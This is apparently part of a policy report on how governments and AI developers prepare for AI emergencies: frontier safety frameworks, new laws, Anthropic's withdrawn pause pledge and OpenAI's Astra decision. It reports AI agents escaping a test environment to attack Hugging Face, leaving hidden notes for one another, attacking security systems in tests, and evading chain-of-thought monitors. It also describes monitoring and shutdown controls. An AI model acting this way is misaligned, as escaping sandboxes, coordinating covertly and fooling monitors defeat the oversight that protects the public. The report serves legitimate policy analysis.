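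The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would begin with less dramatic events. Its report *AI incident reporting* (2024) called on the UK government to collect reports of AI failures, starting with those in its own public services, and to build a team that could investigate them. Officials would use such a system every week, so it would not decay as California's ventilators did, and it would give them a baseline for noticing sudden changes. It would probably miss an unreleased model misbehaving inside a company, where a loss of control might start.

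The Institute for Law & AI argues for "radical optionality", which means keeping a government able to decide well later. It accepts that some safety measures hold back innovation but thinks that others do little to hinder it and preserve this ability. Most of the proposals above would fit this second group, since hiring testers or writing a contact list doesn't force any company to delay a product. The idea helps less with hard cases, such as whether to require approval for new models, because preserving the government's options there means restricting what developers can do.

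### The case against planning for extreme scenarios

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this work prepares for the wrong problem. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used American tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, turned out to miss about two-thirds of cases, which gives hospitals good reason to be careful with the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that high AI test scores do not bring a sudden transformation and that governments will have time to adjust.

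Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that estimates of catastrophic risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and that some measures meant for extreme scenarios make ordinary dangers worse. For example, if a government allows only a few companies to hold powerful models, it creates single points of failure. They favour resilience, meaning protections that limit harm whatever its cause, such as stronger cyber defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

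Past emergencies lend some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. Spare capacity in the UK health service and a large testing network would have helped against both influenza and Covid-19, but an elaborate influenza plan did not. The American list of capabilities, drawn mostly from terrorist scenarios, had the same problem. The evidence that forecasters underestimated AI concerns test scores and task length, and does not show that offices or hospitals change faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Even Project Glasswing was largely about resilience, since it helped defenders repair ordinary software.

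But slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. In the incidents that preceded the accord, models reached other organisations' systems from their developers' own test environments, without a hospital or bank having to adopt them first. Mascellino counts four such cases at Anthropic alone.

Slow adoption can also help the attacker. If a criminal group needs a week to start using a new model to find software flaws, and a hospital needs 60 days to test and install repairs, the hospital is exposed for 53 days. The more cautious the hospital is about using AI to speed up the repairs, the longer it stays exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably respond by improving the hospital's defences, which is right but incomplete. The same delay is the reason for giving defenders early access to a model, as Anthropic did, but this requires someone to recognise that the model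 is dangerous before its release.

General resilience also leaves out some measures that a severe case would need. Better-protected hospitals would limit the damage from an escaped model but would not shut it down. Mengesha and colleagues tentatively rated containment as decisive most often, and containment requires separate powers. A government that funds only what helps in every emergency will never create a legal power to stop particular computers, because that power is of little use in a flood.

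This disagreement, like those about likelihood, matters mainly for expensive preparations. A government persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor could still draft a shutdown order, agree who may sign it and keep a list of night-time contacts at data centres. It would have much better reason to oppose a compulsory three-month delay before every release, or a large secure testing site built for one scenario. To justify either, officials would have to show that spending the same money on ordinary computer security for hospitals would not prevent more harm.

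## What AI developers have prepared

The leading AI developers differ from governments in what they consider unlikely. The UK bases its taxes and spending on modest economic growth, while these developers expect rapid AI progress and plan for it. OpenAI's models improved their score on a hacking exercise from 27% to 76% over about three months in late 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company was preparing as though every new model might greatly help attackers.

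AI developers officially treat a catastrophe caused by their own models as unlikely. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for this kind of risk to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support "very low".

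METR examined the new rating in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

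If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, the progress Anthropic expects will remove the reason for the low rating. The company therefore needs a plan for when the risk is no longer low.

A risk described only as "low" is also hard to budget for. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year and would prevent $100 billion of damage is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 0.3% a year. Two executives could both call the risk low but disagree about the purchase because one means 0.1% and the other means 1%.

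In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* similarly concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. But Anthropic had given METR unpublished material, and METR published its disagreement. The UK's National Capabilities Assessment gets no comparable public scrutiny.

### How a frontier safety framework works

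A frontier safety framework is a dormant plan that sets out what a company will do, and who will decide, if a model crosses a threshold for a dangerous capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the process has four steps:

1. Before releasing a model, staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They decide beforehand which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold.
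2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials.
3. If the model has reached the "High" threshold, the group judges whether the safeguards are good enough for release. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards while it is still developing the model.
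4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The thresholds for automated AI research are the most relevant to fast progress, because AI that speeds up its own development could make every other danger arrive sooner. The table compares these thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

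| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest threshold | AI could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at up to five times the cost, or has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
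| Promised action | Ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical development work and outside review; a delay only under certain competitive conditions | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Strong protection against theft, and a reviewed safety argument before release or wide internal use |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |

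If a new generation of models took 20 weeks to develop in 2024 and automated research cut that to ten, the acceleration could cross Anthropic's threshold, provided it looked likely to continue. It would not cross OpenAI's threshold, which corresponds to four weeks.

Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define in measurable terms, and it has revised the wording twice since February. In July it explained that the threshold would not apply if AI was doing much of the research but only making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

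Company insiders make nearly all these decisions. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, approves the choice of outside reviewers. The trust and the board must also approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would create much of the danger anyway. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, but the check does not cover whether its decisions were sound.

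### What the law now requires

AI developers' frameworks began as voluntary promises. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws make some of the promises legally binding.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 | Legal duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
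| Framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the AI Office and keep it up to date |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

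The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and the fines come from the Act.

California's law penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks, but the penalty is small. If keeping a promise would cost a company $500 million in delayed sales, a $1 million fine would equal 0.2% of the gain from breaking it, even if the state were certain to find out. The European fine is larger. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at more than $40 billion a year, so a 3% fine would be more than $1.2 billion.

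None of these laws requires a company to keep the same framework. In California, a developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. A developer can therefore withdraw a commitment without penalty if it does so publicly, although the state can punish it for breaking one in secret.

### Anthropic activates its ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic was the first of the three to put a major part of its plan into force. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company designed ASL-3 mainly for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

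Anthropic published an outline of the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it used them. The outline, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website, described four layers of protection against misuse:

- limits on who could use a model with reduced safeguards
- software that checks requests and answers as they appear and blocks dangerous ones
- slower, more thorough checks of conversations afterwards
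- a rapid response when someone finds a new way around the other layers.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but it could no longer rule this out, so it accepted that the safeguards might prove unnecessary.

Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security part of the standard. The old version had required the company to defend against all insiders except the most sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new one also excluded other sophisticated insiders and less capable ones under a state's control. Anthropic reasoned that someone seeking help with a weapon was more likely to trick the public model than to steal a copy, and that few employees could steal one. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, objected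 that the company had weakened its requirements at the last minute.

Anthropic's reasoning is plausible when applied to amateur weapon-makers, but the company could have made the same argument months earlier, before it had a product waiting for release. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it was wrong or because the company could not meet it in time.

The activation still shows that a framework can make a company prepare. Someone was responsible for the work, it had a deadline, and staff had built the main components before the threshold was reached. But the activation did not test whether Anthropic would give up a valuable model, because the safeguards were easy enough to add that the company could still release it.

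### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause the development and deployment of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this promise. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

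Anthropic still commits to delaying a model capable of automating AI research in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. Neither situation covers a close race with one careless rival, when the temptation to skip safeguards is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations.

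Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness.
- No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had described the highest of its five levels of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

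The policy also makes the broader argument that if careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace. The strength of this argument depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose Anthropic's work adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' work adds two, for a total of three. If Anthropic paused, the world would be safer if its rivals' share rose to 2.5 points, but more dangerous if they took over its customers and researchers and their share rose to 3.5. A company that wants to keep working has an interest in believing the higher estimate.

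An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Critics replied that the company had known about competitors when it made its safety pledge. One commenter in an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that Anthropic could have written this condition into the policy from the start if the commitment had always depended on other companies. Chris Painter of METR saw the policy change as a move into "triage mode", because methods of assessing risk were falling behind the models, according to a TIME extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

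This is close to a textbook case of time inconsistency. The promise to pause was easy to make when dangerous models were several generations away and became harder to keep as they got closer. Withdrawing it openly was better than keeping it on paper and breaking it later, because governments now know not to count on it. The new policy also requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, a promise it is more likely to keep. But a report can only describe a danger, not stop the work that creates it, as the old plan would have done.

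### OpenAI reaches its "Critical" threshold

OpenAI kept its promise to halt development, and in August 2026 it had to decide what that promise meant. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. For such a model, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

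It had not done so by 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Pauses Astra work that does not meet new security controls; monitors all use of Astra as an agent |
| 18 August | Discloses a two-week pause in part of its training; keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
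| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Rates Astra as Critical and its safeguards as sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Read literally, the framework required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until it had settled on a standard. OpenAI stopped only the work that failed its new controls. It could argue that those controls were the standard, so work that met them could continue. That reading is defensible, but OpenAI had never published a Critical standard, so it was in effect setting the standard and judging its own compliance in the same month.

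It is also unclear how much the threshold contributed to the pause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) presents the pause alongside the framework's promise to stop. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause followed the July break-in, in which other OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in might have led to the same pause even without the framework.

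OpenAI justified resuming by saying that the safeguards had improved. In one set of tests, models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so 56% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the older model. Other layers of protection would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

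OpenAI's monitors partly rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but the result means that one of the safeguards that justified the release was weakening as the models improved.

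Even so, the episode is some evidence against Anthropic's claim that one company cannot sensibly slow down alone. OpenAI held back its largest training run while its rivals carried on, and said the new security work had "incurred great cost". It also remained one of the leading developers. But a delay of weeks is weak evidence that a company would accept one of a year.

The people responsible for such decisions were changing at the same time. The Financial Times reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. In both accounts, specialists in different teams now do the work. The team's former head had moved to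 studying AI that improves itself.

Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 after running another of its safety teams, accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of products. The arrangement may help specialists spot problems sooner, since they sit with the engineers. The Safety Advisory Group, which makes the formal recommendation, is a separate body. But a dormant plan depends on people who know it well, and OpenAI reorganised those people just before it had to use the plan for its most serious decision so far.

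### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

The frameworks mostly assumed that a developer would know when its own models were causing an emergency, and the break-in tested that assumption. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*.

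There had been signs for months. At a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff said that the agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that keeping track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every model using tools in research. The company had also reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. The models were therefore more dangerous inside the company than outside it, although most of the promises in its framework concerned release.

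Like OpenAI, Anthropic missed such behaviour at first. After OpenAI's disclosure, it found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

It is also unclear whether California's law would have required a report. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would probably have been reportable only if it counted as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. That category excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, and requires evidence that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A company's lawyers could argue either side, and might not settle the question within the 15 days allowed.

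In August, OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra's release, according to an official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI handled this news better than it had handled the fault in July, but it was reporting its own decision and did not need to discover a problem first, as it had in July.

The company has since written a much more precise response plan. Its monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rightly makes pausing the default. The monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work it watches, which is a substantial recurring cost for standby capacity.

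In November OpenAI said it could stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

The automatic stop matters more than the 35 seconds the switch takes, because the whole process can take an hour when people have to decide. If the July attack took a matter of hours, as Bloomberg's sources said, an hour's delay could have let the agents complete a large part of it. Reuters' sources described a spree lasting days. OpenAI could measure how long the process takes by triggering a false alert at three in the morning without warning the staff on duty.

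### Rehearsing the "day after"

Developers also plan for a public disaster. On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what they would do after a major AI incident. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* describes scenarios in which an AI system disrupts banks, telecommunications, or power and water supplies. Many people in the industry reportedly expected a major incident within six to twelve months.

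That expectation can be consistent with a "low" official rating, although there is some tension between them. A rogue system that cut off a city's electricity for a day would cause a major incident, but not a catastrophe on the scale that Anthropic rates. OpenAI's framework, for example, covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The companies do not appear to have published the results of these exercises, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are preparing mainly for harm to the public or for the political backlash. Backlash needs a plan too, because ministers might order every similar model offline within hours of a serious incident, and a company that had not prepared for this could cut off hospitals that depended on its product. But an exercise about backlash needs lawyers, lobbyists and press officers, while one about harm needs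 the engineers who can stop a model, and the power companies and government agencies that would deal with the damage.

Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, told Axios that organisations should know whether they could detect an AI system at work in their network and whether they could stop it quickly. A developer could ask a utility that uses its models both questions, then actually run the shutdown on a small part of the utility's network. An exercise that produced only a draft statement and a list of sympathetic politicians would protect the developer more than the public.

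Executives may admit weaknesses in a private exercise that they would hide from a regulator. They could keep the discussion private and still give governments a list of the contacts, legal powers and technical information that were missing. Without that list, officials running their own tabletop exercises would have to guess what the company could do.

### Plans for short timelines

A framework covers one dangerous model at a time and does not set out what a company would do if several years of expected progress arrived in a single year. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, asked for such a plan in *What's the short timeline plan?* in January 2025. Hobbhahn thought it plausible that AI could replace the developers' own leading researchers by about 2027, and argued that companies that shared this view should publish detailed preparations.

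He offered a rough plan that assumed no major scientific breakthrough and little help from governments. Its minimum aims were to protect models from theft and to ensure that the first AI system to greatly speed up safety research was not secretly working against its developers. For the second aim, he wanted companies to keep models' reasoning readable and monitor it closely. OpenAI's finding that Astra was harder to monitor therefore weakens one of the plan's main safeguards.

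Developers have published several partial answers since then. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) treated it as plausible that AI would match skilled people by 2030 and described the research needed to make such AI safe. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, required since February 2026, lists goals such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour. By April the company had met its goal of launching security research projects and replaced it with more detailed goals. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will publish whether it meets them and try not to weaken them just because they prove difficult.

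OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. This would move the check from a model's release to its training. July's failure also happened before any release, during internal security tests. OpenAI described full safety cases, like those in aviation, as an aspiration, and was still writing a framework to put the practice into force.

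OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for developers and governments to pace progress together, and promises detailed proposals later. Anthropic, too, now says that the largest risks need action across the industry. Both companies may well be right, but they can't yet use a plan that depends on an agreement nobody has signed, so each also needs a plan that works without one.

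None of these documents sets out who would do what in the first month after AI took over most of a company's research. Such a plan would specify how much computing power would move to safety work, which experiments would stop, when the company would call the government, and who could overrule the chief executive. Most of this would fit on two pages, and the company could keep the sensitive parts confidential.

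The timetable for checking risks would also have to change. In one of Anthropic's illustrations, computing power and efficiency together normally grow ninefold in a year. If the rate of progress doubled, they would grow ninefold in six months and 81-fold in a year, so a year's normal progress could fit between two of Anthropic's regular risk reports. Anthropic promises an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but at the faster rate, computing power and efficiency together would grow by about 44% in those 30 days. A plan for fast progress could require the analysis before staff used the model for further research.
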